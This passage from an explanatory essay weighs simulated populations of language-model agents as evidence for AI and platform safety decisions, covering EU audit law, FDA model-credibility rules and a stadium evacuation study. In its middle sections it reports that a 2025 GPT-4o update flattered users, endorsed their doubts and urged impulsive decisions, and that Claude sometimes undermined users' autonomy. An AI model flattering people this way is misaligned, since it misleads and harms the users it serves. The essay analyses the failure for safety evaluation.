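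The method can't detect problems that occur less often than about once in 200,000 messages. On a service that handles a billion messages a day, a problem just below that threshold would happen almost 5,000 times a day. The method also covers only one reply at a time, because the user's earlier messages responded to the old model and nobody knows what the user would have written after the new model's reply. In early experiments, OpenAI found that simulating more turns did not improve its forecasts, which is plausible for problems that can appear in a single reply.

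### Harms that take weeks

Emotional reliance on a chatbot can develop even if no single reply is harmful. A person may talk to it every evening for two months and gradually stop calling friends. To reproduce this, a simulated user would have to change over weeks in response to what the chatbot says. The simulators in these studies handle only one conversation, with a fixed persona.

The labs run tests on long conversations, but they present them as stress tests. OpenAI says in its GPT-5.1 system card that its offline tests focus on near-worst cases, using long conversations that contain bad replies from earlier models, whereas its measurements on live traffic show how common a problem is. It says the error rates on its tests for emotional reliance and mental health do not represent average traffic, and the GPT-6 Astra card gives a similar warning about its tests for users under 18. Anthropic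 reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86 per cent of its multi-turn scenarios about suicide and self-harm, compared with 56 per cent for Opus 4.1. It also has new models continue real conversations that had already taken a worrying turn. These tests show whether a model can handle a crisis, but not whether months of use make crises more likely.

A large simulated population would not solve this by itself. The Decoder reported that OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users, or 1.2 million of 800 million people, showed signs of emotional dependence. A realistic population of 1,000 agents would include one or two such users. To reliably detect a rise from 0.15 to 0.20 per cent, a company would need roughly 110,000 agents for each version of the chatbot. Researchers could instead write dependence into the personas, but then they would be choosing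 how common it is, as they did with trolls in simulated forums.

### When real users misled OpenAI

Even tests on real people can mislead if they measure the wrong thing. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

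OpenAI tested the update before launch, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Its offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because the other results were favourable. It later called this the wrong decision. One probable cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened other signals that had limited it.

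The A/B test probably measured users' reactions accurately, since people do like agreement, at least at first. Anthropic later found a related pattern in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. In rare cases Claude undermined people's ability to make their own decisions, and those people initially rated the conversations favourably, according to The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"*.

Simulated users would have been no more reliable. Agents calibrated on thumbs-up ratings would have learned to rate flattery highly and would have approved the same update. Uncalibrated agents might have approved it too, since simulated users rate chatbots more generously than people do.

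Replaying old conversations could have caught this update because the flattery was visible in single replies, but only if someone had asked a grader to look for it. Labs now measure sycophancy directly. Anthropic reports that after it used training data on relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when people asked for such advice. Detecting slower effects requires a longer test on people. A company could keep a random group of users on the old version for several months and compare how they and the other users are doing, including how much they see friends and family, instead of only asking which replies they liked.

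## Regulatory evidence: platform law and the standards medical regulators set for simulation

OpenAI could launch its flattering GPT-4o update without showing its test results to a regulator. In the European Union, the largest platforms must document their evidence before launching some new features, so they have reason to ask whether a simulation would count as evidence.

### What European law asks of platforms

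The strictest rules in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these companies to assess their "systemic risks" every year, and again before they deploy a new function likely to affect them. The risks include illegal content, damage to fundamental rights, effects on elections and public debate, and harm to children and to people's health. Article 35 requires the companies to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find, which can include testing and adapting their recommender systems. Article 37 requires a yearly independent audit. Article 40 gives independent researchers access to platform data. Liesenfeld's *The Legal Significance of Independent Research based on Article 40 DSA* describes this access as a way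 to produce evidence about possible threats to society and democracy.

These articles do not set a standard of accuracy for the evidence. The closest thing to one is recital 90 in the Act's preamble, which guides how courts and regulators interpret the articles but is not binding by itself. Under it, companies should use the best available information and scientific insights, and test their assumptions with the groups most affected. A good simulation might qualify as scientific insight, but it could not meet the second expectation, because questioning simulated teenagers does not test a company's assumptions with real ones.

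Official reports give companies little further help. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together the national regulators, reviewed a year of published risk assessments from 23 platforms and two search engines. It counts risks to minors among the most prominent and warns that recommender systems designed to maximise engagement can make those risks worse. But it declines to call any countermeasure good practice, so it does not settle what evidence would show that one works.

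Münker and colleagues connect the Act directly to simulation. Finding out whether a ranking algorithm causes a risk requires knowing what would have happened under a different algorithm, and they argue that simulation is the best way to learn this because it involves no real users. That claim is fair for outsiders, who cannot run A/B tests, but too strong for the companies, which can. Münker and colleagues also want researchers to publish a score with every simulated finding, showing how closely the agents imitate real users, as a measure of confidence in the finding. The score would be useful, but it should not be read as confidence in a treatment effect, since Li and Ji found that realistic answers did little to predict accurate effects.

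### Simulated environments in audits

Under the audit rules in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), auditors' methods for examining a chatbot or a recommender system should include tests of the system, "such as tests in simulated environments". The phrase most naturally describes a copy of the platform's own software. An auditor could create an account there, have it watch three videos about self-harm, and record what the recommender offers next. That test needs no theory of human behaviour. A simulated population would be used to predict what people do after they see the recommendations, and the wording does not exclude this. However, auditors must gather reliable evidence and reach a "high but not absolute" level of confidence in their conclusions, and few of the simulators in the earlier sections could meet that standard.

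Under the same regulation, the platform has to open its testing environments to the auditor but may not influence which tests the auditor runs or how. An error in a testing environment that the platform supplies counts as a misstatement, just like a false figure in its documents, even if the error is unintentional. If a platform gave its auditor a simulated forum full of unrealistically polite users, this could arguably be a misstatement. Auditors also may not sell the platform consulting or software development related to the matters they audit, and the Act forbids fees that depend on the result. A firm that has just built a platform's simulator therefore should not audit the platform's use of it.

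Even with these protections, the platform chooses and pays its auditor, and the audit covers a past period. Before a launch, the company itself assesses the risk, runs any simulation and decides which results to report.

### How the FDA judges a model

Medical regulators have more experience with companies that submit simulations in their own favour. A manufacturer of metal implants, for example, can simulate the stresses on an implant to argue that it will not break. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, explained how companies should justify such models in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). Its approach builds on *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME)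 known as V&V 40. The standard's main principle is that a model needs more evidence when a decision relies on it more heavily and when a wrong decision would do more damage.

The FDA's 2023 guidance covers only models that start from physical laws or known mechanisms. It excludes machine learning, and so would a simulated population be excluded. But the V&V 40 committee considers its standard general enough for other disciplines, and the FDA has since applied the standard's central ideas to AI in a draft guidance for drug companies, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). Applying those ideas to platforms would be a small further step.

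A company begins with the question of interest, the specific decision or concern that the model will help to settle. In the FDA's 2024 webinar on the device guidance, agency scientist Pras Pathmanathan explained that the question should be narrow and should concern the real world instead of the model. "Is the device safe?" is too broad, while "Does the device resist fatigue fracture under the worst expected load?" is suitable.

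The company then states the context of use, meaning what the model will do and what other evidence will help answer the question. It uses the context of use to work out the model risk, the possibility that the simulation leads to a wrong decision that harms someone. Model risk combines two ratings on a grid. Model influence is how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence, and decision consequence is how serious a wrong decision would be.

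Two hypothetical cases in the FDA's draft show how influence and consequence combine to determine model risk. In one, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and an AI model is the sole basis for deciding which trial participants may go home instead of staying under observation for 24 hours. Influence and consequence are both high, so the model risk is high. In the other, an AI system checks images of vials for the right volume of a drug. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch. This lowers the model's influence and reduces the risk to medium, without any improvement to the model.

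The rating determines how much evidence the company needs. The FDA separates validation from verification, which checks that the software solves its equations correctly. It lists eight kinds of evidence, including laboratory bench tests, comparisons with animals or patients, and "population-based validation". The last is the closest to simulating a population of language-model agents. A company builds a range of virtual patients and compares their results with data from real patients as a group, not patient by patient.

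Each kind of evidence comes in grades. A comparison with a single physical sample ranks lowest, with several samples higher, and with a statistically adequate number highest. A high-risk model should aim for the top grade. The company can show the FDA its plan before collecting the evidence, and afterwards explains in a separate report whether the results were good enough.

One part of the FDA's framework would transfer badly to simulated people. It lets a company skip validation if it offers other evidence that its model can reproduce real behaviour, such as a good fit to the data used to build it, realistic emergent patterns, or plausible assumptions. This is tolerable for an implant because the laws of mechanics also hold for untested loads. Language models do not rest on comparable laws, and the simulations of feeds, forums and voters showed that plausible agents and familiar patterns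 reveal little about a new rule's effect. A platform regulator that borrowed the framework should require validation for anything above low risk.

### Two invented filings

Suppose a video platform sends its regulator two documents, both of which rest on the same simulated population.

| | Filing 1: a shortlist | Filing 2: a safety claim |
|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | Which 3 of our 30 feed designs should we test on adult volunteers? | Will the new feed raise the share of users aged 13 to 17 who are still watching after midnight by more than 1 percentage point? |
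| Context of use | The simulation ranks the designs, and an A/B test decides | The simulation is the only evidence |
| Model influence | Low | High |
| Decision consequence | Low: wasted tests, or a good design lost | High: lost sleep and possible harm to health for many children |
| Model risk | Low | High |
| Evidence needed | Shortlists from past tests that did better than a random choice | Accurate forecasts of how past feed changes affected teenagers, including changes that harmed them |

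The company's first question in the second filing, "Is the feed safe for teenagers?", was too broad for the same reason as "Is the device safe?" The narrower version covers only sleep, so the company would need a separate filing for exposure to videos about eating disorders, for example.

A mediocre simulator may be good enough for the shortlist. If 6 of the 30 designs are real improvements, three picked at random will include at least one about half the time. A simulator that doubles each pick's chance of being an improvement, from 20 to 40 per cent, raises that figure to almost 80 per cent. The company could support a claim of doubling with a few dozen finished A/B tests. But the low rating depends on the volunteers. If the company planned to try the three designs on teenagers straight away, the simulation would again be the only evidence that the trial was safe, and the regulator should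 treat the filing more like the second one.

The safety claim needs evidence that is almost impossible to collect. Suppose the company has records of ten past changes that harmed teenagers, and the simulator flags all ten. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, that record is still compatible with a simulator that misses 26 per cent of harmful changes. To bring that figure below 5 per cent, the simulator would have to flag 59 harmful changes out of 59, and a company is unlikely to have that many on record. The simulator would also have to leave harmless changes alone, because one that flagged every change would catch all the harmful ones too.

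The size of past errors matters too. The FDA expects companies to consider how close a prediction lies to the safety threshold. Suppose the simulation predicts a rise of 0.2 points in late-night viewing and the threshold is 1 point. If the simulator has typically missed by 1.5 points, the prediction is almost no help in judging whether the feed will stay under the limit.

The company could test its feed directly, as the drug manufacturer did with its vials. It could show the new feed to a small group of consenting 16- and 17-year-olds, have an outside team measure their sleep and mood, and widen the group only if nothing goes wrong. A wrong decision about the full launch would still have serious consequences, but the simulation would no longer be the only basis for it.

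### A stadium with 13,000 agents

*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes a case in which public decision-makers acted on a simulated population. From May 2024 to August 2025, the three Carnegie Mellon researchers worked with a university's emergency planning team.

In the first simulation, 100 agents played students reacting online to a lockdown announcement. The team cared about this problem because people misread official messages and spread rumours. It rejected the simulation because much of the real conversation in an emergency takes place on private channels, so nobody could check whether the agents behaved like students. The team switched to simulating an evacuation of the yearly graduation ceremony, because it could observe the ceremony directly.

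The staff criticized each version, and their complaints improved it. When they saw 500 agents leave a simplified stadium at the same speed, they asked about people with disabilities and pointed out that graduates would look for their families. Nobody had mentioned either point in the earlier interviews. The third version, with 3,000 agents, showed crowding along the inner routes well before people reached the exits, and the team used recordings of it to train volunteers for the 2025 ceremony. When the researchers observed that ceremony, more than half of those present were relatives or friends, and the worst congestion formed near the family seating, which the simulation had left out.

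The final version had about 13,000 agents, including relatives and coordinators. GPT-4.1 chose each agent's destination and wrote its messages to others, while a conventional rule-based program moved it through the stadium. The researchers measured how long it took 80 per cent of the agents to leave after a severe-weather warning. Moving the coordinators made little difference. Opening an unused exit in the north-west corner cut the time by 23.0 per cent. A staff member suggested opening a gate behind the stage instead, but the team dropped the idea because it helped less in the simulation.

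The team rewrote its guidance for coordinators and adopted different procedures for different types of emergency. It sent the proposal for the new exit to a formal feasibility review.

The validation behind these decisions was thin. Staff trusted the final version largely because it reproduced where crowds form and the roughly 20 minutes a normal exit takes. But the researchers had added the families after watching the same ceremony, so the match partly reflects fitting. The 2026 ceremony would have been a proper test. A normal exit also involves no fear, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they never saw the crowd under threat and did not test whether the changes make anyone safer. They leave a comparison with conventional crowd models to later work. The advantage of the north-west exit may come mostly from the shape of the stadium, and if so, a model that needs far less computation and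 no language model would have found it.

The team still used the simulation sensibly. It adopted the changes that were cheap and easy to reverse, and sent the expensive one to people who would examine it by other means. The weak point is the decision after the simulation stage, where the team ruled out an option based on the simulation alone, and if the simulation was wrong, nobody will find out.

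Li and colleagues expect simulations to be useful where officials can observe a routine version of the event, control the decisions at stake and measure results in practical terms. They say the governance of online misinformation often fails to meet these conditions. A platform is better placed to meet them than a government because it can observe its users every day and change its own feed. It can measure clicks and watch time, but harms that appear outside the app are much harder to observe.

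### Tests that nobody can run on people

The best argument for accepting simulations is that some tests cannot or should not be run on people. Nobody can stage a bomb threat at a graduation to compare exits, and no platform should expose voters to a fake foreign campaign to see which defence works. The alternative is usually a meeting. The emergency team used to sit around a map with the police and assume that everyone in the crowd would behave alike. A simulation only has to improve on that, and this one did so partly because its mistakes reminded staff of things they knew but had not said. But a meeting never produces a figure like 23.0 per cent, and people are more likely to remember that its conclusions are opinions.

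The FDA's practice suggests a middle course. A metal implant can heat up inside an MRI scanner and burn the tissue around it. Models of this heating are very difficult to check on patients, so companies check them on a laboratory bench. The FDA still requires validation but accepts the closest test that can be done safely. For a platform, that might be an experiment on adult volunteers, or a check of whether a simulator can reproduce a past event, such as Reddit's mass ban, without having seen the outcome.

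*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* proposes a stricter rule, allowing simulations only where researchers can rigorously establish their validity. This rule is right for decisive use but seems too strict for screening, because it would have ruled out the stadium project, where the staff learned a good deal from versions that were plainly wrong.

### Running it until the result suits

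The strongest argument against accepting a simulation as regulatory evidence is that the company running it chooses the model, prompt wording, personas, run length and measure of success, and can try many combinations before anyone else sees a result.

Suppose a new feed harms teenagers and a typical simulation would show this nine times in ten. A company that tries five models with four prompts each runs 20 simulations. If the runs were independent, the chance that at least one shows no harm would be 88 per cent. Runs of this kind share flaws, so the true figure would be lower, but the company can also pick a model whose errors favour its feed, because published research shows which models are too polite or too conformist.

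Companies can also manipulate A/B tests, by stopping them early or picking a convenient measure. But every A/B test takes weeks, involves real users and leaves records that an auditor can ask for, while a simulation leaves records only if the company keeps them. Even an honest team that thinks its feed is safe will look for bugs after a worrying result and stop looking after a reassuring one.

In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, a workshop paper at the human-computer interaction conference CHI, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) propose three rules against this and other abuses. They warn that a simulation may be wrong and that an accurate one may be misused. For example, a model of a crowd at a large event can improve an evacuation plan or help an attacker do the most damage. A model of immigrants' behaviour can help to design services for them or to plan deportations.

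Luo and colleagues' first rule is that officials should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical findings. Biased results gain authority when they enter an official record as the output of a method, and later models may then use them as a baseline. They would keep such simulations out of significant policy decisions unless the developers had checked the simulations against the experience of the people concerned, gathered calibration data with those people, and disclosed what the model cannot capture. Otherwise the record should state prominently that the simulation does not apply to that group. This rule fits the evidence from opinion surveys, where models misrepresented some groups far more than others.

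The second rule is that nobody should simulate a population without its participation. Those affected should help to choose the scenarios and outcomes, see the results in plain language and be able to dispute them formally. This is similar to, but stricter than, recital 90 of the Digital Services Act. Luo and colleagues go too far in wanting to count any gap between a model's output and a community's own account as a failure of the model. People often report their own behaviour inaccurately, such as how long they spend online, so a gap should prompt an investigation before anyone decides which is wrong.

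The third rule, accountability, deals with gaming most directly. The official record should name who commissioned the simulation, who chose its scenarios and who validated it. The party that commissions a simulation should not control its validation, and people affected by a decision should be able to challenge it. Luo and colleagues also want developers to publish "simulation development and deployment reports" and update them with successes and failures as others use the system.

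They expect governments to adopt these simulations slowly, which would leave time to agree on norms, and they think even voluntary guidelines could work while the field is small. Legislatures may be slow to adopt them, but companies are moving faster, as Amazon's and Shopify's simulated shoppers show, and companies have stronger reasons to ignore a voluntary rule.

### Conditions for accepting a simulation

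A regulator or a lab's safety board could turn these concerns into requirements whose strictness depends on the model risk. Disclosing the method might be enough for a shortlist, but a company making a safety claim should meet all of the conditions below and still provide some human evidence.

Companies would have to register the model, the prompts, the number of runs and the result that would count as harm before running the simulation they intend to submit. The FDA's practice of discussing a credibility plan in advance is a precedent. Registration works less well here than in medicine, because a platform can secretly rehearse a simulation as often as it likes and register the version that gave the result it wanted, which a drug company cannot do with a large trial on patients.

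Independent reruns reduce this problem. An auditor would take the company's description of the policy, write new prompts and run the simulation on models from at least two other developers. If the feed looks harmless only with the company's own settings, the filing would fail. The EU's audit rules already let auditors access testing environments and choose their tests. The company would have to preserve the exact model it used, because developers change and withdraw commercial models, and a rerun on a newer version may give a different result for reasons unrelated to the policy. Auditors might need to keep some details confidential, since a published simulator of a moderation system could help people evade it.

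Agreement between models does not show that they are right, so the regulator also needs held-out experiments, meaning tests on people whose results were not used to build the simulator. Results from the company's archive are a poor choice because its staff already know them. Dated forecasts of future A/B tests avoid this problem. The company would have to file a forecast for every test of a certain type that it starts in, say, the next six months, so that it could not report only its successes.

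A more accurate simulator needs fewer tests to show that it beats a simple guess. In the Amazon tests, always guessing "positive" was right 57 per cent of the time. A simulator that gets the direction right 80 per cent of the time would need about 25 tests to have a good chance of showing that it beats this guess, and one that is right 70 per cent of the time would need about 85. Platforms that run tests constantly could reach either number within months, but a small AI company with a few releases a year could not. Its regulator should not accept a simulation as decisive evidence because of three or four matches.

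Every filing should therefore report such baselines next to the simulator's score, including a forecast of no effect and a single question to a language model without simulated people. It should also report the simulator's errors in predicting the size of effects, and separate results for the groups most at risk. Outside researchers could help check these figures if Article 40 gave them access to records of past experiments.

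The last condition applies after launch. In its draft guidance on AI, the FDA warns that a model's performance can drift when new data differ from the data used to develop it, and expects companies to maintain the model's credibility over its life. For a platform, that means keeping some users on the old version for a long period, comparing them with everyone else to check the simulated forecast, and agreeing beforehand on the result that would force it to withdraw the change. This protects users only from harms the platform measures, and some users will already have been harmed by the time it acts.

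OpenAI already followed part of this procedure when it replayed old conversations, fixing a baseline in advance and checking its forecasts after release. Large platforms in Europe could do the same in their yearly risk assessments by listing every simulated forecast they relied on beside what happened after launch.
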